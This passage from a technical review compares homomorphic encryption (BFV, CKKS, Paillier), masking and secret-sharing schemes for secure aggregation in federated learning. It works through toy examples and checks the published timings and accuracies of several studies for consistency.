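An earlier study of the attacks had argued that smudging hurts CKKS more than BFV, because noise that large destroys the precision of an approximate result. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues show that a larger scale restores the precision, and that the two schemes then need nearly the same q. If L is the total noise after decryption and the clients want results accurate to within ε, the conditions are roughly

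BFV: q > 2·t·L + t²

CKKS: q > 2·L·(1/ε + 1)

At the same precision, t is about 1/ε, and the schemes differ only by a t² term. This term is negligible at 27 bits of precision and matters only when t is comparable to the noise. It comes from rounding in standard BFV decryption, and dividing by Δ instead removes it.

The timings agree with the formulas. On one core of a laptop processor, with 1.6 million parameters, 16 clients and 45 bits of precision, a round took 3.9 seconds with either BFV or CKKS, including 1.1 seconds for encryption and 2.5 for decryption. With 32 clients and 60 bits, a round took 8.7 seconds with BFV and 8.0 with CKKS.

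### Cancelling the noise instead of drowning it

Smudging hides noise that nobody can compute, because encrypting under a joint public key mixes in other clients' noise. In September 2026 the same three researchers published a scheme without a joint public key. In *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026), each client encrypts under its own secret key and remembers the noise it used. All the clients use the same random polynomial a, and a new one for each ciphertext. Client i sends

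b_i = −a·(s_i + r_i) + e_i + Δ·m_i

and later the decryption share

h_i = a·s_i − e_i + f_i

Here f_i is fresh noise of ordinary size, and the r_i are random polynomials that the clients choose together during setup so that they add up to zero. Adding all the b_i and h_i gives Δ times the sum of the updates, plus the sum of the f_i. The original noise cancels, so no smudging is needed to hide it. Without the r_i, anyone could add b_i to h_i and read client i's update. Each client sends one polynomial per ciphertext instead of two, and can compute its decryption shares in advance.

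The researchers compared this scheme with joint-key encryption and full smudging, using 32 clients and 16.4 million parameters on a single processor core. The times, in seconds, cover one client's encryption and decryption plus the addition of all the ciphertexts.

| Stage | Own keys, BFV | Own keys, CKKS | Joint key, BFV | Joint key, CKKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 2.56 | 2.53 | 6.45 | 12.61 |
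| Adding ciphertexts | 1.42 | 1.43 | 2.44 | 3.13 |
| Decryption | 2.13 | 2.34 | 28.76 | 37.29 |
| Total | 6.12 | 6.35 | 37.65 | 53.03 |

Most of the gain is in decryption, where the joint-key clients spend much of their time sampling and adding very large noise. The new scheme also needs only n = 2,048 and a 42-bit q, compared with n = 8,192 and a 120-bit q for joint-key encryption. The advantage over joint-key encryption holds for both BFV and CKKS. However, CKKS decryption slowed to 13 seconds in a test with a 92-bit q, because the code had to rebuild numbers too long for one machine word.

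Running time is proportional to the number of ciphertexts, so these figures scale down to the example network. With 32 clients, the network's update would take about 0.03 seconds with clients' own keys and 0.19 seconds with a joint key. Repeating the joint-key work for 21 neighbourhoods would take about four seconds, far less than the 26 seconds that D2-MHE needed with less noise.

The scheme in which each client has its own key cannot handle dropout, because the r_i cancel only if every client's ciphertext is in the sum. The researchers suggest a new setup each round when participation varies. Setup takes each client less than a second even with 512 clients, but repeating it doesn't help if a client drops out between setup and decryption.

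*One-Shot Secure Aggregation* uses CKKS with a separate key for each client and removes the decryption round. Each client computes the decryption share for its own ciphertext and sends it with c_0. The share and c_0 together would reveal the client's update, so the client hides the share under pairwise masks. The cryptographic work took less than a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer.

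### Graphics processors

Ring-LWE encryption suits graphics processors (GPUs) because each stage of a number-theoretic transform consists of n/2 independent multiplications, and a client can process its ciphertexts in parallel. GPU libraries exist for both BFV and CKKS, but their designers mostly focus on multiplying encrypted numbers and resetting noise, which summing gradients doesn't require.

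The BFV and CKKS timings above show little of this potential. Xu and colleagues' server had eight GPUs, but SEAL runs on ordinary processor cores, and the two studies by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues each used a single core. For the example network, a GPU would probably save little time, because a few million multiplications take only milliseconds on a processor and moving the data to and from the GPU also takes time. A model with millions of parameters fills thousands of ciphertexts, enough to keep a GPU busy.

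## Paillier encryption

Paillier encryption, which Pascal Paillier published in 1999, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number and returns exact sums without noise. BFV instead adds lattice noise to hide an update and processes thousands of numbers together. Each Paillier ciphertext takes one very large exponentiation, so the computing time depends almost entirely on how many ciphertexts an update fills.

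### Why multiplying ciphertexts adds the messages

The owner of a key picks two large secret primes and publishes their product M, which has 2,048 bits for a 2,048-bit key. To encrypt an integer x between 0 and M − 1, a client draws a random number r. In the version that *FedCAPrivacy* (2025), a federated learning scheme, uses, the client then computes

c = (1 + M)^x · r^M (mod M²)

The factor (1 + M)^x encodes the message x. It expands to 1 + xM plus terms divisible by M², which are zero modulo M², so the client can compute 1 + xM directly with one multiplication. The scheme has to work modulo M², with numbers twice as long as the key, because xM is zero modulo M and the message would be lost.

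The factor r^M is the mask. Nobody knows an efficient way to tell such a power from any other number modulo M² without the primes. Computing r^M takes nearly all the work of encryption. It is the modular exponentiation counted earlier at roughly 25 million word-sized products.

Multiplying an encryption of x by an encryption of y gives

(1 + M)^x · r^M · (1 + M)^y · s^M = (1 + M)^(x+y) · (r·s)^M

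which is a valid encryption of x + y with the random number r·s. Anyone can do this without a key, and it takes only about 8,000 word-sized products.

Decryption needs λ, the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1, where p and q are the prime factors of M. Modulo M², r^M raised to the power λ is 1, so c^λ is 1 + xλM. The key owner subtracts 1, divides by M, and divides by λ modulo M to get x. An owner who knows the primes can work modulo p² and q² separately, which takes about a quarter of the arithmetic.

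With the primes 5 and 7, M is 35, M² is 1,225 and λ is 12. The three clients encode 5, −9 and 2 as before, and −9 becomes 35 − 9 = 26.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded update x | 5 | 26 | 2 |
| 1 + 35x | 176 | 911 | 71 |
| Random r | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| r³⁵ modulo 1,225 | 18 | 607 | 324 |
| Ciphertext | 718 | 502 | 954 |

The product of the three ciphertexts is 894 modulo 1,225. Raising it to the power 12 gives 386, and (386 − 1)/35 is 11. Dividing by 12 modulo 35 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 12 × 3 = 36, which is 1 modulo 35. This gives 33, which stands for −2, the correct sum.

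### Splitting the decryption exponent

In the federated design of *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017), all clients hold the same private key, and a server without the key adds their ciphertexts. *Secure Sum Outperforms Homomorphic Encryption in (Current) Collaborative Deep Learning* (Boer and Kramer, 2020) points out that a server colluding with a single client can then read every client's updates. Without a server, the design fails because a client's neighbours would receive its ciphertexts and also hold the key to decrypt them.

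Threshold Paillier gives each client only a share of the key. The decryption exponent d is a multiple of λ and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by M, so c^d equals 1 + xM. The clients' shares are random numbers that add up to d. Each client raises the ciphertext c to the power of its share, and the product of the results is c^d.

In the toy example, d is 36, and the clients might hold shares of 10, 19 and 7. Their partial decryptions of 894 are 51, 229 and 264. The product of these modulo 1,225 is 1,156, which is 1 + 33 × 35, so the sum is again 33. Splitting d with Shamir's scheme instead lets any large enough group of clients decrypt, but makes the exponents somewhat longer.

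A partial decryption takes more work than an encryption. In the usual construction, the exponent d has about 4,096 bits, which doubles the number of multiplications. Clients also cannot use the Chinese remainder theorem to speed up the calculation, because no client may know the primes.

When all 100 clients need the same sum, each computes one partial decryption per ciphertext, and this number doesn't grow with the number of clients. In a sparse network every client needs a different sum, so a client with 20 neighbours computes 21 partial decryptions, just as it would compute 21 conversion shares in D2-MHE. Xu and colleagues cite this linear growth with the number of neighbours in their comparison with BFV.

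Creating the key is also harder than in BFV, where the clients add up their public parts. A Paillier key requires the product of two primes that no client may know, so the group needs either a trusted dealer or a slow joint protocol. *Robust Fully Distributed Minibatch Gradient Descent with Privacy Preservation* (Danner, Berta and colleagues, 2018) raises this objection to an earlier scheme that split one private key among a few nodes. In that paper's method, the groups of clients change with every training step, so each step would need a new key and a trusted server to make it.

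One scheme avoids shared keys by giving each client its own Paillier key pair. The clients in a step form a random tree. Each client splits its gradient into four random parts that add up to it and encrypts them under the keys of its four closest ancestors. The ancestors add up what they receive from below and pass it on, until the client at the root can read the total. Colluders learn a partial sum only if four of them sit in an unbroken chain. If a client drops out, the sum omits its branch and the round continues.

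### Packing many gradients into one plaintext

A 2,048-bit plaintext that holds one 32-bit number is more than 98% empty. Clients can fill it by writing several numbers side by side, as long as they leave room for the sums to grow. If one client writes 12 and 34 as 1234 and another writes 56 and 78 as 5678, the total is 6912, which splits into 69 and 12. The correct sums are 68 and 112, but adding 34 and 78 carried a digit into the neighbouring field. With one spare digit per field, the clients write 012034 and 056078, and the total, 068112, splits correctly into 68 and 112.

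In binary, the spare digits are called guard bits. A sum of 100 numbers needs seven of them, because 2⁷ = 128 is greater than 100, so each 32-bit value takes up 39 bits. A 2,048-bit plaintext then holds 52 values, so the example network needs 1,530 encryptions instead of 79,510. A client can store a negative number −k as 2³² − k and reduce each decrypted field modulo 2³².

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *BatchCrypt*, timed the encryption of 900,000 numbers, one per ciphertext, on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors. Scaling their times to the example network gives these estimates:

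| Key size (bits) | Measured, 900,000 encryptions (s) | Example, unpacked (s) | Values per ciphertext | Ciphertexts when packed | Example, packed (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 217 | 19 | 26 | 3,059 | 0.7 |
| 2,048 | 1,153 | 102 | 52 | 1,530 | 2.0 |
| 3,072 | 3,111 | 275 | 78 | 1,020 | 3.5 |

The times work out at 1.3 milliseconds per encryption for the 2,048-bit key. That is too fast for one core to compute 25 million word-sized products, so all 16 processors probably shared the work. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, tripling the key length makes the computation take 14 times as long, although they say that the time grows linearly with key size. Packing reduces the slowdown because a longer key lets each ciphertext hold more values. Going from 2,048 to 3,072 bits makes each encryption take 2.7 times as long, but a packed update only 1.8 times as long. Doubling the key length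 should make a packed update take about four times as long. Xu and colleagues measured 6.4 to 7.7 times, so their Paillier clients probably did not use the longer key to pack more values into each ciphertext.

Packing saves the most time on slow hardware. Danner and colleagues measured 0.3 seconds per 2,048-bit encryption on an Android device running unoptimised Java. At that speed, encrypting an update of the example network would take 6.6 hours unpacked and just under eight minutes packed.

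Threshold decryption in a sparse network undoes much of the gain. A client with 20 neighbours must compute 21 × 1,530 = 32,130 partial decryptions each round. At Zhang and colleagues' speed, and assuming twice the work per exponentiation, this takes about 80 seconds, while encrypting the update once takes two seconds.

Packed Paillier takes far more computation than BFV. Its 1,530 exponentiations require about 38 billion word-sized products, whereas BFV encryption of the same update requires around 9 million. The measured gap is smaller, at a factor of 185. In *A Secure Federated Learning*, Stan, Thouvenot and colleagues (2022) encrypted 10,000 weights at 32-bit precision, with ten clients and parameters for 128-bit security. A client needed 2.7 seconds with packed Paillier and 0.015 seconds with BFV. Their Paillier code was already a fast variant, which computes its mask by multiplying together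 a random subset of precomputed encryptions of zero instead of performing an exponentiation.

### BatchCrypt and quantised gradients

Clients can speed up Paillier encryption by rounding their gradients more coarsely, because each ciphertext can then hold more values. In 2018, Danner and colleagues rounded every gradient entry at random to −1, 0 or 1, and packed 10,000 entries into 69 ciphertexts for groups of up to 67 clients. Two kinds of linear classifier trained this way on spam emails and news articles learned virtually as well as with full precision. Even so, one training step for a group of that size took an estimated 256 seconds.

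BatchCrypt is the best-known scheme of this kind. Earlier papers had mentioned packing, but Zhang and colleagues judge that none had a workable implementation for federated learning. They built BatchCrypt into FATE, an industrial framework from the Chinese bank WeBank, for small groups of organisations that share one private key and send ciphertexts to a server.

Each client clips the largest entries in a layer, rounds the rest to 16-bit signed integers, and packs 100 of them into a 2,048-bit plaintext with two zero bits between adjacent values. The scheme chooses the clipping limit by assuming that gradients follow a bell curve and balancing the error from clipping against the error from rounding. Two sign bits per value let a client tell whether an overflowing sum was too large or too small.

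Clients prevent overflow by dividing their values by the number of clients before rounding. This uses some of the 16 bits as guard bits, which reduces precision by about three bits with the nine clients in the tests and would reduce it by nearly seven with 100.

The nine clients ran in five data centres on three continents. The times below are for one training iteration, including communication:

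| Model | Parameters | One value per ciphertext (s) | BatchCrypt (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, clothing images | 101,770 | 211.9 | 9.1 | 23 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.25 million | 2,725.7 | 38.5 | 71 |
| LSTM, Shakespeare text | 4.02 million | 8,777.7 | 94.6 | 93 |

The smallest model resembles the example network but has 128 neurons in its hidden layer instead of 100. Encrypting its update took 126 seconds without packing and 1.6 seconds with it. Packing cuts the encryption work by a factor of about 100 for every model, but the smallest model gains less overall because its clients spend most of the remaining time waiting for network communication.

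A whole training run speeds up less than each iteration does, because training with rounded gradients can take more passes over the data. The clothing classifier needed 68 passes with 16-bit gradients and 40 without rounding. Zhang and colleagues project that its training time would fall from 122.5 hours to 8.9, a factor of 14. Unencrypted training would take 3.2 hours. Their claim that rounding lowers accuracy by less than 1% holds for 16 bits but not for 8 bits, which lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 74.0% to 71.5%.

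Clients in this setting already share a private key, so they don't need public-key encryption. *FLASHE* (2021), a scheme on the same FATE platform, uses a symmetric key for both encryption and decryption, and the server can still add ciphertexts. It lengthened training by at most 6% compared with no encryption.

The other way to speed up Paillier encryption is to use faster hardware. Each squaring in an exponentiation needs the result of the previous one, so little of the work can be done in parallel. Zhang and colleagues cite a specialised chip that sped up Paillier encryption only threefold. But separate ciphertexts are independent, so a graphics processor (GPU) can work on many at once. NVIDIA's framework for federated learning now includes GPU-accelerated homomorphic encryption for training decision trees, which *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via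 NVIDIA FLARE* (2025) describes as much faster than the alternatives on the market. *Parallel Collaborative ADMM Privacy Computing and Adaptive GPU Acceleration* (2026) combines Paillier with GPUs for networks of edge devices, and notes that homomorphic encryption is poorly suited to ordinary GPU designs. GPUs also don't reduce the size of the ciphertexts, whereas packing reduces both their size and the amount of computation.

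### Comparisons with secret sharing

By operation count, secret sharing takes far less computation than Paillier encryption. Packed Shamir sharing of the whole example update takes 16.7 million modular multiplications per client, about as much arithmetic as two Paillier encryptions. Two older studies that timed both approaches also found secret sharing much faster than homomorphic encryption, though neither tested packed Paillier.

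*Decentralized Collaborative Learning with Probabilistic Data Protection* (Idé and Raymond, 2021) tests secure summation in networks without a server. Each agent holds one number, and the agents compute the sum by repeatedly averaging with their neighbours in a sparse network until the error falls below one part in 100,000. One version of the test hides the numbers with Shamir shares, and the other uses Paillier encryption.

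| Agents | Shamir (s) | Paillier (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.159 | 155 | 975 |
| 11 | 0.485 | 288 | 594 |
| 13 | 0.458 | 375 | 819 |
| 17 | 0.671 | 574 | 855 |
| 19 | 2.24 | 699 | 312 |

Each agent had only one number, so there was nothing to pack. The Paillier version also used a new 1,024-bit key for every message, and finding the two 512-bit primes for a key takes much longer than one encryption. The ratios therefore reflect the time spent generating keys at least as much as the time taken by Paillier itself. Idé and Raymond acknowledge that a better implementation could narrow the gap. Their Shamir version tolerates no dropout because its polynomials need shares from every agent.

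Boer and Kramer tested a simpler kind of sharing on a real neural network with 109,386 parameters. Each party splits its update into random pieces that add up to it, keeps one, and sends the others to higher-numbered parties over AES-encrypted channels. Every party adds up the pieces it holds and sends the total to one collector. Even if all but two parties collude, they learn only the sum of the other two parties' updates.

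Boer and Kramer's full training run took 6 minutes with 3 parties and 35 minutes with 20, on four threads. They compare this with 2.5 hours on 20 threads for homomorphic encryption, but they did not run the homomorphic scheme because its code was not available to them. Phong and colleagues published the 2.5-hour figure for their LWE-based scheme, not their Paillier one. The comparison is therefore evidence against the lattice software of 2017, but little evidence about Paillier.

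The gap per iteration is smaller. With ten parties and one thread, an iteration took 0.46 seconds with secure sums and 2.18 seconds with the LWE scheme, including communication. Each party's work in the secure sum grows with the number of parties. Boer and Kramer calculate that secure sums lose their advantage above 66 parties if the sum has to withstand the largest possible collusion, though their calculation leaves out the server's time.

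Stan and colleagues got the opposite result and found homomorphic encryption faster. For five clients and 1,000 weights, packed Paillier took 0.24 seconds to encrypt, 0.07 to add and 0.05 to decrypt, while Shamir sharing among three computing parties took 11.8 seconds. But they ran the sharing through MP-SPDZ, a general framework for computing on secret data, and each party sent 84 megabytes. Sharing and adding 1,000 numbers takes a few thousand multiplications, which take well under a millisecond, so nearly all of the 11.8 seconds must be overhead from the framework. Stan and colleagues say that a specialised protocol would do better.

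### Factoring and quantum computers

A large quantum computer could factor M with Shor's algorithm and then decrypt every ciphertext made with that key, including any that an eavesdropper recorded years earlier. A longer key would not help much, because the algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the length of M. LWE masks and BFV have no known weakness of this kind.

A November 2024 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, would deprecate 2,048-bit RSA keys after 2030 and disallow RSA keys of every size after 2035. The draft does not cover Paillier, which is not a NIST standard, but a Paillier modulus is as hard to factor as an RSA modulus of the same length.

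## One comparison across clients, model size, dropout and dataset

Operation counts give only a rough ranking of the schemes, because software handles some kinds of arithmetic much faster than others. Ghavamipour and colleagues timed packed sharing, LWE masking and pairwise masking, which they jointly call PPDL, on the same machines and compared the results with published times for BFV and Paillier.

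The protocols were written in Python and the models trained with PyTorch, on a cluster with an Intel Xeon Gold 6150 processor, an Nvidia V100 GPU and 128 gigabytes of memory. Every client exchanges messages with every other. One series of tests increased the number of clients from 10 to 1,000, with each client protecting 50,000 parameters. Another increased the size of the update from ten numbers to a million. Both series included dropout of up to 30%. In the first series, 20% of the clients were semi-honest, which corresponds to T = 20 in the example with 100 clients. All times are for one training iteration.

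BFV and Paillier appear only in a third comparison, between two datasets. Ghavamipour and colleagues took the times for those two schemes from Xu and colleagues, who had used different hardware and connected each client to a fifth of the others.

### More clients

Most of the results are curves, and the text gives mainly their end points. These are the times in seconds for 50,000 parameters:

| Scheme | 10 clients | 1,000 clients | Growth |
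|---|---|---|---|
| Packed sharing | 12.22 | 694.79 | 57-fold |
| LWE masking | 0.16 | 16.43 | 103-fold |
| Pairwise masking, no dropout | 0.71 | 0.71 | none |

Packed sharing was by far the slowest, taking more than eleven minutes per iteration with 1,000 clients. By the earlier count, one client performs m·N·(1 + T/K) multiplications for sharing and m·(T + K) for recovery. Both grow a hundredfold over this range if T and K stay in proportion to N. The measured time grew only 57-fold, which may be because part of the work doesn't depend on the number of clients. The total work of all clients would have grown 10,000-fold, so the times are probably for a single client. Ghavamipour and colleagues' recovery formula, nT²/K, also predicts 10,000-fold growth, so it overstates the increase.

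Secret sharing accounts for most of the time LWE masking takes. The main masking computation, the product A·s, is the same size for any number of clients, but the clients also have to share their secrets, which Ghavamipour and colleagues say should have at least 710 entries. Sharing 710 values instead of 50,000 is about a seventieth of the work, and a seventieth of the packed-sharing times is 0.17 seconds for 10 clients and 9.9 seconds for 1,000. The measured times for LWE masking were 0.16 and 16.43 seconds. The 71 million multiply-adds for the two matrix products add little. Adding up 1,000 masked updates may explain some of the remaining difference.

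The time for pairwise masking stays at 0.71 seconds as the number of clients grows, even though a client with 999 partners has to expand about a hundred times as many masks as a client with nine. At the speed implied by the dropout tests below, the extra masks should add about a quarter of a second. The 0.71 seconds therefore looks like a fixed overhead, perhaps for setting up keys, that excludes the time to expand the masks.

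LWE masking was more than four times as fast as pairwise masking with 10 clients, but pairwise masking was 23 times as fast with 1,000 clients and no dropout. If the LWE time grows in proportion to the number of clients, the two schemes take the same time at about 43 clients.

These gaps are much wider than the differences in operation counts. With 1,000 clients, T = 200 and K = 500, a client in the packed scheme performs about 105 million modular multiplications. In the LWE scheme it performs 71 million multiply-adds and 50 million additions, and in the pairwise scheme it generates 50 million random numbers for its masks. These totals differ by less than a factor of three, but the times differ by a factor of almost a thousand, probably because matrix products and random numbers come from fast compiled libraries, while the polynomial arithmetic of secret sharing ran in ordinary Python, at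 about 6.6 microseconds per multiplication.

### Longer updates

For the second series, Ghavamipour and colleagues don't state the number of clients. The times are again in seconds.

| Scheme | 10 values | 1,000,000 values | 1,000,000 values, 30% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed sharing | 0.11 | 760.58 | 983.88 |
| LWE masking | 0.66 | 0.73 | little change |
| Pairwise masking | 0.76 | 0.77 | 11.25 |

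Packed sharing takes a fixed 0.1 seconds or so, plus 0.76 milliseconds per value. This linear growth is expected from the count, since each group of K parameters needs its own polynomial.

The same figures predict the LWE time. Sharing 710 values at 0.76 milliseconds each takes 0.54 seconds, and the fixed overhead brings the total to 0.65 seconds. The measured time for the shortest update was 0.66 seconds. LWE masking takes about as long as packed sharing of a 710-value update, however long the real update is. For updates of fewer than 710 values, packed sharing is faster, and with ten values it was the fastest of the three. Few neural networks are that small, but packed sharing is the faster choice for a group that only wants to sum a few hundred statistics.

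The LWE curve is flat only over the range the test covered, because the matrix products grow with the model. For a million parameters they take 1.4 billion multiply-adds, which would need 1.6 seconds at the single-core speed Stevens and colleagues reached. In this test the time rose by only 0.07 seconds. The GPU, or all the processor's cores together, could compute the products that fast if the clients generated and stored the matrix beforehand, which would take 2.8 gigabytes. If the time for the products keeps growing at this rate, it would match the time for secret sharing at around ten million parameters, where the matrix would fill 28 gigabytes.

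The reported time for pairwise masking without dropout is just as flat. With 100 clients and a million parameters, a client has to generate 100 million numbers for its masks, which should add roughly half a second. The reported time rose by 0.01 seconds, which also suggests that it excludes generating the masks.

These timings contradict the complexity formulas of Ghavamipour and colleagues, in which the cost of secret sharing depends on model size for both masking schemes but not for packed sharing.

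### Dropout

Dropout slows pairwise masking the most. With 1,000 clients and 50,000 parameters, its time rose from 0.71 to 49.50 seconds when 30% of the clients were missing. Recovery requires generating 210,000 pairwise masks (300 missing clients × 700 survivors), or 10.5 billion numbers, so the extra 48.8 seconds come to 4.6 nanoseconds per number. The measured time must be for one recovery, because if it covered the work of all 700 survivors, each of them would have generated 42 gigabytes of masks in 0.07 seconds.

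The test with a million parameters, where 30% dropout added 10.5 seconds, allows a second check. If that test had 100 clients, recovery would need 2,100 masks of a million numbers each, which works out to 5.0 nanoseconds per number. The close agreement with the first check supports the count and suggests that the test did use about 100 clients.

The number of masks grows with the square of the group size, so the same dropout rate adds far less time in a small group. With 100 clients and 50,000 parameters, 30% dropout should add only about half a second.

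Dropout had little effect on LWE masking time, as expected from its operation count. With 1,000 clients and no dropout, LWE masking was much slower than pairwise masking, but at 30% dropout it was about three times as fast. Based on the time per mask, the two schemes should take the same time when 73 of the 1,000 clients (about 7%) drop out.

A group's dropout ratio can pass 7% without any client leaving. Taiello, Önen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Let them drop* that protocols often treat stragglers, the clients that answer late, as dropouts. The overhead of secure aggregation then depends strongly on the dropout ratio. In the federated learning measurements in *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022), running time rises rapidly with dropout for three protocols, including *SecAgg*, the pairwise protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, and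 the sparse-graph version by Bell and colleagues. Having fewer pairs therefore doesn't remove the problem.

In the PPDL algorithm, each client adds a personal mask to its update but shares only its private key, and no step of the published algorithm removes the personal masks from the sum. A working version would need the other clients to rebuild the seeds of these masks. With 700 survivors and 50,000 parameters, regenerating the personal masks would take less than 0.2 seconds at the speed above, so the omission affects correctness but hardly changes the speed comparison.

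Packed sharing of a million values took 29% longer with 30% dropout. Based on the number of multiplications, the time should have stayed almost the same or fallen slightly. But planning for dropout lowers K, from 80 to 50 in the earlier example, which requires 60% more polynomials. If each polynomial also adds some overhead in Python, such as setting up the random values, a 29% increase is plausible.

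This comparison has no dropout figures for BFV or Paillier. The BFV scheme cannot decrypt when a key holder is missing, so any dropout time for it would have to include restarting the round.

### Two datasets, or two networks

The third comparison is the only one with all five schemes. It gives the seconds needed for one iteration on MNIST and on CIFAR-10.

| Scheme | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
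| Packed sharing | 20.93 | 513.18 | 24.5 |
| LWE masking | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Pairwise masking | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| BFV | 26.2 | 62.19 | 2.4 |
| Paillier | 59.54 | 106.42 | 1.8 |

Each of the five schemes receives a vector of gradients or weights, and the amount of computation depends on the vector's length, not on the training data. Two updates of equal length take equally long to protect, even if one comes from digits and the other from photographs. This is at odds with Ghavamipour and colleagues' conclusion that packed sharing scales poorly with "data complexity".

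Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, is harder to classify than MNIST, and the unprotected model reaches about 87% accuracy on it instead of 96%. But its images are the same size as MNIST's and the clients train the same network of 79,510 parameters, so the cryptography should take exactly as long. It takes longer on CIFAR-10 because the clients train a larger network there.

That network has two convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, followed by three fully connected layers with 384, 384 and 10 neurons. The last two layers have 147,840 and 3,850 parameters. The first fully connected layer adds 384 weights for each output of the convolutions, but the number of outputs depends on the number of filters, which the description doesn't give. If packed sharing takes the same time per parameter on both datasets, the network has about two million parameters.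 That would require around 4,700 outputs from the convolutions, an ordinary size for such a network.

The computation in BFV and Paillier is also proportional to the number of parameters, once there are enough to fill several ciphertexts. But their times grew only 2.4-fold and 1.8-fold, which would mean the same network has fewer than 200,000 parameters. So the times for packed sharing and for the encryption schemes cannot both be proportional to the size of one network.

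In the table, how packed sharing compares with encryption depends on the size of the network. On MNIST it was faster than both BFV and Paillier, but on CIFAR-10 it took eight times as long as BFV and almost five times as long as Paillier. Xu and colleagues had argued that clients should not secret-share their gradients directly, because each client would have to send shares to all the others in every iteration. They also noted that one packed share can't hold more values than there are neighbours, whereas one of their BFV ciphertexts holds 1,024 values whatever the size of the group. The CIFAR-10 result supports their argument against sharing the whole update, but not an argument against secret sharing in general, since the two fastest schemes in the table also use it, though only for short secrets.

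Masking was more than a hundred times as fast as BFV on MNIST and about 260 to 300 times as fast on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues' unprotected training times were 2.3 and 17 seconds per iteration. Masking would add a quarter of a second, which is small by comparison, but packed sharing would lengthen the 17-second iteration to almost nine minutes.

The masking times in this table are also only about a third of those in the test of longer updates, where every update took at least 0.66 seconds. Packed sharing on MNIST took 0.26 milliseconds per parameter, close to the 0.24 milliseconds measured with ten clients. So the PPDL figures in the table probably come from about ten clients, although Ghavamipour and colleagues don't state the number. The borrowed figures come from 100 clients.

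### What the fast schemes did to accuracy

Speed is only useful if the model still learns. Ghavamipour and colleagues trained with 50 and with 100 clients on four datasets, splitting the images at random so that every client held a similar mix. The fourth dataset, SVHN, consists of house numbers from street photographs. They also tested DLDP, a method that adds differential-privacy noise to the updates without any cryptography. These are the accuracies in per cent for 50 clients:

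| Dataset | No protection | Packed sharing | Pairwise masking | LWE masking | DLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.56 | 96.52 | 96.22 | 89.12 | 89.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.48 | 87.22 | 86.92 | 83.01 | 83.19 |
| SVHN | 92.92 | 92.61 | 91.82 | 83.03 | 83.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.46 | 73.98 | 73.90 | 62.12 | 62.74 |

Packed sharing stayed within half a percentage point of unprotected training in every test. Pairwise masking lost at most 1.1 points. Both schemes return the correct sum up to rounding, so differences of this size probably come from chance variation between training runs.

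LWE masking lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 12.3 percentage points. The largest loss was on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, where accuracy fell from 74.46% to 62.12%. With 100 clients, the loss on CIFAR-10 was 9 points. If this loss were a property of the scheme, a group that chose LWE masking for its speed would have to accept a much worse model.

The loss in accuracy comes from the noise added for differential privacy, as it did in the tests of Stevens and colleagues. LWE masking was less accurate than DLDP, which has the privacy noise but no masks, in all eight tests, but never by more than 0.73 points. Without the privacy noise, LWE masking should be about as accurate as the other two schemes and just as fast.

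The privacy noise gives protection that the exact schemes lack, and the guarantee is stronger when ε is smaller. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for rare failures. On CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, ε was 11.31, which allows a factor of about 82,000. An outcome with a chance of one in 10,000 without that person's record could be almost certain with it. On MNIST, ε was 9.25, which allows a factor of about 10,000. Xu and colleagues consider a model with ε above 8 open to attacks that work out whether a record was in the training data. The formal guarantee in these tests is therefore weak, and the accuracy loss looks large for the protection gained.

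At the same ε, LWE masking should have been clearly more accurate than DLDP, because clients whose updates stay hidden can each add just a fraction of the noise. *Dropout-Robust Robust Mechanisms for DP-DME* (2026), a paper on estimating averages under differential privacy, reports that the noise each client needs without such protection is often prohibitively high, and that secure aggregation can reduce it substantially. LWE masking was not clearly more accurate, which suggests either that its clients added as much noise as if they had no masks, or that the two values of ε measure protection against different observers.

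Dropout makes the privacy noise harder to set. The sum lacks each missing client's share of the noise, so at 30% dropout it has only 70% of the planned noise variance. To keep the stated ε in such a round, clients would have to add more noise in advance, which would further lower accuracy in rounds where nobody drops out.

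## Whether the published timings can be compared

Ghavamipour and colleagues say they kept model architectures and configurations identical for all five schemes in their table, but the BFV and Paillier times come from an experiment by Xu and colleagues. The checks that follow appear in neither paper and use only arithmetic on the published figures. They can show that two numbers are inconsistent, but rarely why.

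### What came with the copied times

Some differences between the two experiments hardly matter. Both teams used Intel Xeon Gold processors, a 6150 and a 6130, whose base clock speeds differ by less than 30%. The copied totals include one-off key setup, but leaving it out lowers the MNIST time only from 26.2 to 25.5 seconds for BFV and from 59.5 to 56.6 for Paillier.

The two papers trained their models differently. Ghavamipour and colleagues used batches of 128 images, and Xu and colleagues used batches of 256. With 100 clients and no protection, Ghavamipour and colleagues reached 96.24% accuracy on MNIST, and Xu and colleagues reached 92.43%. Both also tested the noise-only method DLDP on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and ε = 11.31, where Ghavamipour and colleagues got 62.56% and Xu and colleagues got 52.9%. These differences don't affect how long it takes to encrypt an update of a given length,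 but the accuracies from the two papers can't be compared directly.

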